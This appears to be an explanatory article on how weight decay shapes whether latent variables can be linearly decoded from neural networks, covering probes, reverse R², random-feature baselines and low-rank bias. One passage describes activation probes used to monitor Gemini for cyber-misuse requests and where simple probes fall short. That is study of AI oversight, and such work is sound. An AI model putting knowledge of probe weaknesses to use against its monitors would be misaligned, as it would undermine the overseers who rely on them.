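# How weight decay affects whether latent variables can be read linearly from a neural network

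## What are weight decay, latent variables and linear decodability?

Weight decay is a routine training technique that shrinks each of a neural network's weights (its adjustable numbers) by a small fraction at every training step, in addition to any change made in response to the data. Latent variables are the hidden quantities that generate the data, such as the position of an object in a picture or the state of a game board. A latent variable is linearly decodable if a weighted sum of the network's activations (the values it computes from an input) recovers it quite accurately. Researchers often find such variables in trained networks, even though the networks receive only the pixels or the list of moves.

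Most large language models are trained with weight decay, which acts on the weights that produce those internal numbers. So some apparently general facts about neural networks could be results of this training setting.

### Features and latents

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, such as the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. For an input x, the outputs are a list f(x) of d numbers, called the layer's activations or features. Interpretability researchers also use "feature" for a single concept that the activations encode, as in "a gender feature".

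Latent variables, written z, are quantities in the process that generated the data. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) generated cartoon scenes from known latents: the position, facing direction and skin hue of each of four people, and the position of each of two animals. With real photographs, someone has to decide which quantities count as latents and then label them.

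A target latent is one that the network learns to output during training, and an untaught latent is one that it never has to output. The same paper has examples of both. A small simulated network learned to output two coordinates, which makes them targets. DINOv3, a vision model that Meta trained on unlabelled images, never had to output the positions of the animals in a scene, so those positions are untaught latents.

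A network's output is usually a linear map of its last layer of features, so the network can only learn to output a target latent by making it linearly readable in that layer. Finding it there is therefore not very surprising. There is no similar guarantee for latents the network isn't trained to output.

### Linear probes and forward R²

To check whether a latent is readable, a researcher freezes the trained network, runs it on inputs with known latents, and fits

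ẑ = w · f(x) + b

where the weights w and the constant b are the only numbers that change. This is a linear probe. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers, since taking the measurement leaves the network as it was. Their probes sorted images into classes. For a latent that is a number, like a position, the usual score is

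forward R² = 1 − (mean of (z − ẑ)²) / (variance of z)

on data that played no part in fitting the probe. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than guessing the average every time. In the simulation of Kutluozen and colleagues the two target latents reached 1.000. For DINOv3, a probe on 768 activations averaged 0.88 over the twelve position coordinates of the people and animals. That is high, but it still leaves a typical error of about a third of the latent's normal spread.

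Researchers use a linear probe because a more powerful one could do the difficult computation itself, and we would then learn little about the network from its success. Alain and Bengio compared a photograph of a lion with the raw computer code of the same image. The code contains at least as much information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only in the photograph. Similarly, later layers of a network can't add information about the input, but they can make it easier to use. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of probes for the image's class fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% at the last block of layers.

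### An example in two dimensions

Take two features, x₁ and x₂, each equal to +1 or −1. The four possible inputs sit at the corners of a square.

| x₁ | x₂ | Are the signs equal? | x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | yes | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | no | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | no | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | yes | +1 |

Each coordinate is trivially decodable. To read x₁, set w = (1, 0) and b = 0, and forward R² is 1.

No linear probe can read whether the signs of x₁ and x₂ are equal. The same is true of whether they differ, which computer scientists call exclusive or (XOR), because a probe that could answer one question could answer the other. To see why, suppose some score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b were positive at the two "yes" corners and negative at the two "no" corners. When the scores at the "yes" corners are added, the w terms cancel and leave 2b, so b must be positive. The scores at the "no" corners also add up to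 2b, so b must be negative, which is a contradiction. A least-squares fit to the last column sets every coefficient to zero and gets a forward R² of 0, even though x₁ and x₂ completely determine the answer.

Adding the product x₁x₂ as a third feature solves the problem. The probe w = (0, 0, 1) then reads the answer perfectly, although the new feature adds no information. Every yes-or-no question about the four corners is now linearly decodable, because any function on those four points can be written as a weighted sum of a constant, x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂.

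Suppose instead that the third feature is tiny, 0.01 · x₁x₂. The probe needs a weight of 100 to recover x₁x₂, but forward R² is still exactly 1. The third feature carries only about 0.005% of the features' total variance, so a latent can be perfectly decodable and still account for almost none of the representation's variance.

The XOR problem also occurs in real networks. OthelloGPT is a small language model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that linear probes for whether a disc was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine" or "yours") reached 99% in a middle layer. A disc's colour depends on who owns it and whose turn it is, just as the last column of the table depends on the first two, so colour can be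 hard to read linearly even when ownership is easy to read.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Findings like the 99% probe feed a broader idea. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear if its features (in the sense of concepts) correspond to directions in the space of activations. They point out that such concepts are easy for the next layer to use, because a layer starts by taking weighted sums. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks do store concepts this way. Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, split it in two:

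- The weak form holds that some or many of the concepts a network uses are directions.
- The strong form holds that all of them are, or the vast majority.

Smith thought there was considerable evidence for the weak form but that the strong form was much more speculative. The strong form now looks false if "all" is taken literally. Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples, including language models that place the days of the week around a circle. How much a circle counts against linearity depends on how the hypothesis is worded. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, note that a circle lies in a plane, and that a claim about planes is as linear as a claim about single directions. A linear probe could recover the two coordinates of a day on such a circle, but the days would not fall in order from Monday to Sunday along any single direction.

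The problem with the weak form is that it's very hard to refute. Lee and colleagues argue that success with one concept in one model is little evidence about other concepts or models, so a claim of linearity is testable only if it specifies the model, layer, concept and data. By that standard, two networks that differ only in weight decay are different models, and a result from one needs checking in the other.

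### What depends on linear readability

Probes are used in research, but companies also use them to monitor deployed models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest probe's score is the average of w · x over the text, where x is the activation at each token (a word or piece of a word). The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds little computation. The best probes did about as well as asking a Gemini model to judge the request, at over 10,000 times lower cost. The findings informed probes that Google DeepMind now runs on Gemini.

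However, those best probes were not purely linear, and simple probes did badly on long inputs. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) likewise replaces the usual linear readout with a small recurrent network, which carries a memory along the text, and reports better accuracy. Monitoring is simpler and takes less compute when a concept is linear, but linearity isn't strictly required.

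Steering leans on linearity much harder. Here the researcher changes the model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations as it runs:

h′ = h + α · Δ · d

where h is the activation, d is a direction for some concept, Δ is the typical distance between the concept's two states, and α sets the strength. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, pushed a small Qwen model from English towards Chinese along one such direction. The share of Chinese characters in the output reached 0.994, against 0.027 for a random push of the same size. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found directions for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that worked both as probes and as controls. Adding the "blissful" direction to the text of an activity raised the model's preference for that activity by 212 points on the Elo scale, which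 chess players use for ratings. The "hostile" direction lowered it by 303.

But a direction that is good for detecting a concept may not be good for controlling it. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that ordinary probes rely partly on directions with little effect on the rest of the network. Restricting the probes to more influential directions improved steering by a median of 118% in Gemma models and 17% in Llama models, with little loss in detection. Yao and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for caution. If the scale of one axis of the activations doubles, a steering vector along that axis must double to have the same effect, while the matching probe weight must halve. Braun (2025) argues in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering also becomes unreliable when a behaviour is not well approximated by a single direction.

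### Weight decay and the L2 penalty

The textbook way to keep weights small is to add a penalty to the loss L, the measure of error that training reduces:

L(θ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ‖²

Here θ stands for all the weights, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and λ sets the strength. This is the L2 penalty. Its gradient is λθ, so a step of plain gradient descent with learning rate γ becomes

θ ← θ − γ(∇L + λθ) = (1 − γλ)θ − γ∇L

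Each weight shrinks by the fraction γλ and takes its usual gradient step. For this optimizer, the penalty and weight decay are the same.

They come apart in Adam, the adaptive optimizer behind much of modern deep learning. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been. If the penalty sits inside the loss, Adam divides the penalty's pull as well. Take two weights of equal size, one with gradients around 100 and the other with gradients around 1: the first gets roughly a hundredth of the shrinkage. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proved that for optimizers of this kind no choice of L2 coefficient reproduces true weight decay. Their remedy, AdamW, keeps the shrinkage out of the division. In the form now common it has two parts:

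gradient step: θ′ = θ − γ · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

decay: θ_new = θ′ − γλθ

where m̂ is a running average of the gradient, v̂ is a running average of its square, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. All weights now shrink at the same rate. Loshchilov and Hutter also complained that software libraries often labelled the L2 penalty "weight decay", so the label in an older experiment with Adam may be misleading.

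The usual choice for language models is λ = 0.1, according to *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026), and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same figure. With a learning rate of 0.001, weight decay then shrinks each weight by 0.01% per step. A weight with no gradient would fall to about 37% of its starting size after 10,000 steps. The effect of λ depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. Kutluozen and colleagues used λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.002 in their simulation, so a weight with no gradient would shrink to about 2% of its starting size over the 2,000 steps.

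The effects of weight decay are less settled than the formulas suggest. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) found in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* that it can raise the effective learning rate or make the output less sensitive to small changes in the input, depending on the optimizer and the architecture. Han and colleagues note that in language models, which are often trained on their data only once, weight decay mainly stabilizes training. It is also part of explanations of grokking, in which a network starts to generalize long after it has fitted its training data. Changing λ could therefore alter how a network stores latents through more than one mechanism.

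The tiny third feature suggests one of them. Recovering x₁x₂ from 0.01 · x₁x₂ took a weight of 100, which adds 10,000 to the sum of squares. A network trained with weight decay to output the product would do better to enlarge the feature and read it with a small weight. The latent would then fill more of the representation, which researchers measure by predicting the features from the latents (the reverse R²), but forward R² would stay at 1. The simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues fits this pattern. Forward R² was 1.000 both with λ = 1 and without weight decay, but the latents filled more of the features when λ was 1. The simulation used only two target latents and a small network. For larger models and for latents the network isn't trained to output, it is still an open question whether λ determines that a latent is decodable, how much of the representation it fills, or neither.

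## When does a linear probe succeed without a learned linear structure?

A linear probe can recover latents from an untrained network if the network is wide enough, because its random initial weights already produce features from which a linear map can reconstruct almost any smooth latent. A high forward R² is therefore weak evidence that training made a latent linear. The score also depends on how the researcher fits the probe and which latent they choose.

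### Why random features are enough

Kutluozen and colleagues prove this by adapting an older result about random features, which are the activations of a network with untrained random weights. Let ψ(x; ω) be one such feature, where ω stands for its random weights, and suppose that its size never exceeds K. The network has d of these features, each with its own random ω. The proof has four steps:

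1. Assume that the latent is a weighted average over all possible random features, z(x) = E[β(ω) · ψ(x; ω)]. The function β gives each feature its weight, and the average of β² is at most B². Latents that vary smoothly with the input have a small B. Jagged ones have a large B, or don't fit the assumption at all.
2. A real network has only d features, so average over those: ẑ(x) = (1/d) · Σ β(ωᵢ) · ψ(x; ωᵢ). This is a linear probe, because each β(ωᵢ)/d is just a number that multiplies a feature.
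3. An average over d random draws misses the true average by an amount that shrinks as d grows, as in an opinion poll. Here the expected squared error is at most K²B²/d.
4. For k latents, the expected errors add up to at most kK²B²/d. Markov's inequality limits how often a positive quantity can be far above its average. It implies that the total error is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, once

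d ≥ k · K² · B² / (ε · δ)

With two latents, K = B = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, this comes to 2,000 features. Fewer can be enough in practice. In the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, a random network with about 100 features gave an almost perfect readout of two latents.

The proof does not rely on the network having been trained. All the knowledge about the latent is in β, which the researcher obtains by fitting the probe to labelled examples.

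When there are few possible inputs, a linear probe can succeed even if the latent isn't smooth. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, trained a small transformer on artificial sentences with a vocabulary of 32 symbols. There are only 32 possible beginnings at the first position and 256 at the second, fewer than the layer's 768 activations. They point out that even a random layer then makes every function of the beginning linearly readable, as the third feature did for the four corners of the square.

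### Comparing a probe with something simpler

The proof describes what happens as the width grows, so it may not apply at the widths people use. On their cartoon scenes, Kutluozen and colleagues got a forward R² of 0.91 from the pretrained DINOv3 and 0.66 from the same architecture with random weights, so training made a clear difference at 768 features. But a ResNet-50 with random weights, which has 2,048 features, reached 0.95, slightly above the trained one's 0.93.

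A linear probe on the raw colour values of the images, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, reached 0.995, higher than the probes on any of these networks. Each person and animal in these scenes moves within its own lane, so positions are already almost linear in the pixels. DINOv3's high score mostly shows that the network preserves the positions.

Language models need similar baselines. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which standard statistics found apparent responses to photographs of people in a dead salmon's brain scan. The paper proposes fitting the same probe to many randomized copies of a network. If the probe scores at least as well on m of 100 copies as on the trained network, the p-value is (1 + m)/101.

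In BERT, an older language model, probes for whether a film review was positive beat random guessing at every layer, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the randomized copies. The test used only 1,000 sentences, so it could have missed a modest effect. The trained network's advantage did grow in later layers. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, beat those on the copies only in the middle layers.

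A third test examined how the small language model Pythia-160m represents the latitude and longitude of named places. The embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for each token before its first layer, already gave a forward R² of about 0.45. Passing them through randomized layers lowered it to about 0.38, and the trained layers eventually did better than the random ones. The embeddings were also trained, so this comparison isolates only what the later layers add.

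### The penalty inside the probe

Researchers usually fit linear probes by ridge regression, which minimizes

Σ (z − w · f(x) − b)² + α · ‖w‖²

The second term is again an L2 penalty, but on the probe's weights instead of the network's. The researcher chooses its strength α, and the penalty makes it harder for the probe to read latents that the network stores in small features.

The third feature in the four-corner example, 0.01 · x₁x₂, needs a probe weight of 100. With 5,000 training examples and α = 1, ridge regression gives a weight of about 33, and forward R² drops from 1 to 0.56. With the same network and latent but α = 0.001, forward R² returns to almost exactly 1.

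Kutluozen and colleagues saw a similar effect with DINOv3. They first used α = 1 for both the pretrained and random networks, and got a forward R² of 0.88 for the pretrained network and 0.33 for the random one. But the random networks' features had 14 to 29 times less total variance than the pretrained features, so the same α penalized them much more. They then chose α by cross-validation, keeping the value that predicted best on held-out parts of the training data. The random network's score doubled to 0.66, while the pretrained network's rose only to 0.91. Most of the apparent benefit of pretraining had come from the penalty, although a gap remained, especially for the small animals.

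If weight decay changes the scale of the features, a probe with a fixed regularization strength α could make a latent look more decodable in one network than in another when only the scale differs. Cross-validating α separately for each network avoids most of this problem.

### Which latent the researcher asks for

OthelloGPT is the classic example of how much the choice of latent matters. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves, then probed whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares in every layer, not much better than the 27–29% for a network with random weights. A small nonlinear probe reduced the error to 1.7%, so they concluded that the model encoded the board nonlinearly.

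In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same model and changed only the labels, to "mine", "yours" and "empty". This raised linear accuracy from about 75% to 99%. To check that the model used the probe's directions, they added them to the activations to flip a disc. The model's predicted moves then differed from the legal moves on the altered board by 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the intervention.

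A latent can also be readable without being useful to the network. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) found that a one-layer model encoded the board linearly, but editing that encoding had little effect on the model's next move. In the eight-layer model, edits to the last two layers also had little effect, even though probes there were close to their most accurate.

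A low score on a linear probe, like the one for colours, also doesn't show that a latent is missing. Lee and colleagues cite a similar case from language, in which a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences better than linear probes did.

### Floors and ceilings

More recent work asks what scores like 75% are worth. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each probe with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the best score available from some simple part or summary of the input, and the ceiling is the best score available from the whole input. For a target T and simple information O,

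floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

and the ceiling has the same formula with the full input in place of O. The gap between them is the headroom, and the useful number is the share of it that the probe recovers:

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For OthelloGPT, Garg used accuracy instead of R². The ceiling is 1 because the moves fully determine the board. Garg based the floor on a record of who placed a disc on each square and when, which leaves out later flips.

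| Labels | Floor | Linear probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black / white / empty | 0.80 | 0.745 | −0.30 |
| Mine / theirs / empty | 0.81 | 0.986 | 0.92 |

The score of 0.745 is higher than the 0.46 from always guessing the most common label, but lower than the floor, which is what a program could score without knowing that discs can flip. Garg allowed nonlinear methods for the floor, but even a linear readout of the same record reached 0.76. The result for "mine" and "theirs" is much stronger evidence, because the probe recovers nearly everything that the flips add.

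Garg applied the same method to published probes of Meta's older Llama 2 language models. Gurnee and Tegmark had reported that these models represent where places are. For places around the world, predicting location from the spelling of the name alone gave an R² of 0.61, but the probes reached 0.88 to 0.91, so the claim largely holds up. For places within New York City, spelling gave 0.33 and the probes 0.22 to 0.36, so there was no clear evidence of a map beyond the borough names and numbers in the text. Probes for a user's age, gender, education and social status scored 0.94 to 0.98, while a simple classifier that saw only the words of the conversation scored 0.92 to 0.98.

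A probe's R² should also be compared with its ceiling, the highest R² the data allow. In a small transformer that Garg trained to combine the results of simulated studies, forward R² for one latent fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on a new kind of data. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data contained less information about the latent. The share of headroom barely changed (0.78 before, 0.82 after), so the lower R² is not evidence that the representation broke down.

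These methods make forward R² more informative, but it still only measures whether a latent can be read.

### What counts as a linear world model

To ask how much of the representation the latents make up, Kutluozen and colleagues define a linear world model. The features must have the form

f(x) = W z̃(x) + μ + ε(x), with E‖ε(x)‖² ≤ σ² · ‖W‖²

where z̃ is the latents, rescaled so that they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. W is a matrix, μ is a constant, and ε is everything in the features that isn't linear in the latents. Since ‖W‖², the sum of the squared entries of W, equals the variance that the latents contribute, σ² limits how large the rest can be in comparison. If σ² is 0, the features are an exact linear image of the latents plus a constant. If it is 0.1, the latents account for at least 91% of the variance.

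This is a much stronger condition than linear decodability. The other extreme is what they call a kernel machine, a large set of nonlinear features from which a linear map happens to be able to read the latents. A wide random network is an example. They propose three tests for where a network falls between the two extremes.

**Reverse R².** Here the regression runs the other way, from the latents to the features:

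reverse R² = 1 − E‖f(x) − W_rev z(x) − μ‖² / E‖f(x) − E[f]‖²

where W_rev and μ are the least-squares fit. Suppose that two features equal two latents with variance 1, and 98 other features, also with variance 1, have no linear relationship to them. Forward R² is 1, but reverse R² is only 2/100. Neuroscientists use the same pair of measurements to compare artificial networks with brains. For example, *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) predicts neurons from a model's units and then the units from the neurons.

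Cagnetta and Acevedo found that a probe could read one hidden variable of the sentence almost perfectly from the third layer of their trained transformer, although that variable explained no more than about 10% of the activations' variance. They also warn that correlated variables inflate probe scores. If the activations contain only a word, a probe will still partly predict any hidden variable correlated with that word. They avoid this by predicting the activations from all the variables at once, so that they credit each one only with what the others can't explain.

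A reverse R² of 0.2 is hard to interpret alone, because it may be close to the most that a few latents could ever explain. The ceiling for r independent latents is

C_r = (λ₁ + … + λ_r) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)

where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the features along their principal components, from largest to smallest. (They have nothing to do with the strength of weight decay.) A linear image of r latents fills at most r dimensions, and no r dimensions contain more variance than the top r principal components. Dividing reverse R² by C_r gives the share of the ceiling.

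**Spectral concentration.** This test asks whether the latents line up with the largest directions in the features:

SC = (1/r) · Σ R²(PCᵢ from z), for i = 1 to r

R²(PCᵢ from z) is the share of the i-th principal component's variance that the latents predict linearly. The top r components count equally, regardless of their variance.

In a transfer test, researchers fit a probe under one condition, keep its weights w fixed, and measure how well w · f(x) tracks the latent under another. Kutluozen and colleagues drew the same kinds of scenes in two styles, an underwater world and a Western one. They fitted the probe in one style and measured the correlation between its output and the latent in the other. A probe that relies on incidental features of the first style should do badly in the second.

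### Results for pretrained vision models

DINOv3 easily passes the ordinary probe test but falls far short of a linear world model. With the original fixed penalty, its forward R² was 0.88, but its raw reverse R² was 0.18, compared with 0.02 for the random network. In the underwater scenes, DINOv3 reached 35% of the ceiling of 0.61, and the random network reached 5%.

The table gives the cross-validated results, averaged over both styles, with the pretrained network first and its random counterpart second.

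| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration | Transfer correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.257 / 0.023 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3, base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.188 / 0.023 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.169 / 0.024 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
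| CLIP | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.174 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.325 / 0.220 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.40 / 0.35 | 0.27 / 0.46 |

For DINOv3 and CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, pretraining clearly did more than supply a rich set of random features. Reverse R² was at least seven times as high as in the random networks, while forward R² was at most twice as high. The transfer results are more mixed. The random version of CLIP transferred almost as well as the trained one, and the random ResNet-50 transferred better than its trained version.

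The positions could be decoded better from the largest DINOv3 model than from the smallest, but they accounted for a smaller share of the largest model's variance. Decoding performance and share of variance can therefore move in opposite directions, so a study of weight decay that reports only one could easily mislead.

The results were similar for photographs. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces with 40 labelled attributes, pretrained networks reached 28–36% of the ceiling, while random networks reached 7–11%.

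DINOv3 has to be useful for many tasks, and twelve positions in a cartoon are a small part of what it might need to represent, so its low reverse scores are not a defect. Kutluozen and colleagues don't expect general-purpose networks to be linear world models. In their simulation, only the network trained with weight decay came close, and its only task was to output the two latents.

### Limits of the three tests

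High scores don't prove that a network has learned a linear world model. On dSprites, a set of images of simple shapes, DINOv3 had a reverse R² of 0.61 with random weights and only 0.09 when pretrained. On 3D Shapes, which shows a single object in a plain setting, the scores were 0.67 and 0.11. In images this simple, a few factors such as position and colour account for much of the variation in the pixels, so they also account for much of the variation in the representations of a random network that stays close to its input. Spectral concentration can also be high without training. In the simulation, it was 0.71 for a random network of width 1,024.

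Low scores are also ambiguous, because they rule out a linear world model only for the latents the researcher listed, in the form the researcher recorded them. Suppose a network stores an angle θ as a circle, using the two features cos θ and sin θ. These features depend only on θ, but reverse R² is only about 0.30 if the researcher records θ as a number from −π to π, compared with 1 if the researcher records cos θ and sin θ. The same problem would arise with the circle of weekdays in language models.

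The way cyclic factors are encoded can reverse a comparison between networks. On 3D Shapes, Kutluozen and colleagues found that pretrained DINOv3 scored 0.56 below its random version when they encoded cyclic factors as sines and cosines, but 0.08 above it when they encoded every factor as a plain number. The difference changed sign in two of the six network-dataset pairs they checked.

The tests also undercount latents in small or rarely active directions, because such a latent may contribute almost nothing to the total variance even when it matters a great deal to the network's output. These include latents in superposition, where a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest looking for such latents with transfer tests or sparse autoencoders, which try to break activations into many directions that are rarely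 active at the same time.

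## How does weight decay lower the rank of a network?

Weight decay lowers the rank of a network where the network multiplies weight matrices together. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. For example, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank 2 turns every input into a mixture of the same two output vectors. When weight decay shrinks both matrices in a product, it can completely remove the product's weakest directions, which it doesn't do to a matrix that stands alone. This helps explain how a few latent variables can come to take up all of a network's features, but low rank alone doesn't make a latent variable linearly readable.

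### Two numbers with a fixed product

Suppose a network uses two weights, a and b, only through their product, and the data require ab = 4. The L2 penalty depends on how the network splits the product. With a = 4 and b = 1, (a² + b²)/2 is 8.5. With a = b = 2, it is 4. No other split does better, because (|a| − |b|)² can't be negative, and expanding it gives

(a² + b²)/2 ≥ |ab|

with equality when |a| = |b|. For ab = m, the smallest possible penalty is therefore |m|. A squared penalty on the factors acts as an absolute-value penalty on the product.

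The two penalties behave differently near zero. The slope of λm²/2 is λm, so the pull towards zero weakens as m shrinks, and m never reaches zero. The slope of λ|m| stays at λ however small m is, which is enough to push a weak product all the way to zero.

### The same identity for matrices

Any matrix W has a singular value decomposition, W = USVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular input directions, and the columns of U are perpendicular output directions. W maps each input direction to its output direction, scaled by the corresponding singular value (s₁, s₂, ...) on the diagonal of S. The rank of W is the number of singular values above zero, and the nuclear norm, ‖W‖\*, is the sum of the singular values.

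Now let W = ABᵀ, and let ‖A‖² be the sum of A's squared entries. The argument for two numbers carries over:

1. The sum of the singular values equals the trace of UᵀWV, which is the sum of the products of matching entries in UᵀA and VᵀB.
2. By the inequality for two numbers, each of those products is at most half the sum of the two squared entries. The whole sum is therefore at most (‖UᵀA‖² + ‖VᵀB‖²)/2.
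3. U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1, so multiplying by Uᵀ or Vᵀ can't increase a norm. The sum is at most (‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)/2.
4. The even split A = U√S, B = V√S reaches this bound, since ‖A‖² and ‖B‖² then both equal the sum of the singular values.

So the smallest value of (‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)/2, over all A and B whose product is W, is ‖W‖\*.

This identity is well known from matrix completion, where the task is to fill in a table from a few of its entries. It describes the cheapest split, however, and training might settle on another one. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, proved that it doesn't. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W. Where training with the penalty comes to rest,

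λA = −GB and λB = −GᵀA

Multiplying the first equation by Aᵀ and the second by Bᵀ gives right-hand sides that are transposes of each other. The left-hand sides, λAᵀA and λBᵀB, are symmetric, so they are equal, and therefore AᵀA = BᵀB. This is the matrix version of |a| = |b|, and it makes the penalty equal to the nuclear norm.

The matrices also become balanced before training ends. In gradient descent with very small steps, the imbalance AᵀA − BᵀB shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt), where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. With λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.001, the imbalance falls to 37% of its previous size every 5,000 steps. With λ = 0, it never shrinks. AdamW doesn't guarantee this rate, but in experiments by Kobayashi and colleagues, the imbalance also vanished under AdamW, and did so faster at higher λ.

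### How small singular values become zero

The simplest case is a network that has to match a target matrix M, with the loss ½‖ABᵀ − M‖². The best product keeps the singular directions of M, so each singular value m of the target becomes a separate problem: choose s ≥ 0 to minimize

½(s − m)² + λs

The derivative is s − m + λ. If m is larger than λ, the minimum is at s = m − λ. Otherwise the derivative is never negative, and the minimum is at s = 0. This rule is called soft-thresholding. A single matrix W with the ordinary penalty (λ/2)‖W‖² has its minimum at s = m/(1 + λ) instead. With λ = 0.2, the results are:

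| Singular value of the target | Learned by a product ABᵀ | Learned by a single matrix W |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.083 |

The product drops from rank 2 to rank 1, while the single matrix only gets smaller. Kobayashi and colleagues checked the rule by training two 5 × 5 matrices on a target with singular values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The learned singular values fell linearly as λ rose, and each reached zero when λ equaled the corresponding target value.

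Real losses are more complicated, but the penalty works the same way. A direction starting from zero grows only if strengthening it reduces the loss at a rate above λ. The rank therefore depends on the data as well as on λ, and a network will keep every direction if each one reduces the loss enough to outweigh the penalty.

Weight decay also clears out what is left of the random starting weights. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025), in *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, show this for a linear model with learning rate γ. After t steps of gradient descent, its weights are

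(1 − γλ)ᵗ · (starting weights) + (a weighted sum of the training inputs)

Gradient updates only add multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so without weight decay, the initial weights in every other direction would never change. Weight decay shrinks them toward zero. This second effect doesn't require a product of matrices, but it only removes directions that are absent from the training inputs.

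### Products of many matrices

Take a network of L layers with no nonlinear functions between them (L now stands for depth, not the loss). It computes the product of L matrices. The cheapest way to build a number s from L factors is to make each one s^(1/L), which costs L · s^(2/L) in squared weights. For matrices, the least total is

‖W₁‖² + … + ‖W_L‖² = L · Σ sᵢ^(2/L)

where the sᵢ are the singular values of the whole product. Jacot, Golikov and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Learning in L2-regularized DNNs*, describe this as a Schatten norm penalty with p = 2/L, which means that it adds up the singular values after raising each to the power p. The nuclear norm is the case L = 2. The table gives the cost per layer, s^(2/L), of a strong and a weak direction.

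| Layers | s = 3 | s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 1.02 | 0.95 |

With the same λ, weight decay penalizes weak directions much more in a deeper network. It adds almost no penalty for the weak direction in a single layer, but with 100 layers it penalizes that direction nearly as much as the strong one, so the total penalty is roughly proportional to the number of directions the network uses.

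### Networks with nonlinear layers

There is no such formula for deep networks with ReLUs. Researchers work instead with the representation cost of a function f, the smallest sum of squared weights with which the network can compute it:

R(f) = min ‖θ‖², over all weights θ that compute f

Adding λ‖θ‖² to the loss is then equivalent to adding λR(f). In *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, Jacot (2022) proved that as the number of layers grows, R(f)/L settles between two kinds of rank:

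- The Jacobian rank is the largest number of independent directions in which the output can move when the input changes slightly.
- The bottleneck rank is the smallest k for which the function can squeeze its input into k numbers and compute the output from those.

Copying k numbers through a layer takes k weights of size 1, whose squares sum to k. A very deep network can compress the input to k numbers in its first few layers, copy them through the middle layers, and compute the output in its last few. Its average sum of squared weights per layer therefore approaches k, which is the upper limit. Jacot trained a 13-layer network on a function of bottleneck rank 4 with 50 inputs and 50 outputs. The activations in the middle layers had approximately rank 4, although each layer had 100 units.

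A network can learn a rank lower than that of the true function. A function of bottleneck rank 1 can fit any finite set of examples by placing them along a line and then bending the line through all the required outputs. Jacot proved that the best solution for an extremely deep network is close to rank 1 even when the true function isn't. With more data, such a solution incurs a larger weight-decay penalty, and gradient descent didn't find one in practice. But in a later experiment in *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* (Jacot, 2023), the learned rank fell as depth increased at a fixed λ of 0.001, until networks with more than 25 layers failed to train and all their weights went to zero.

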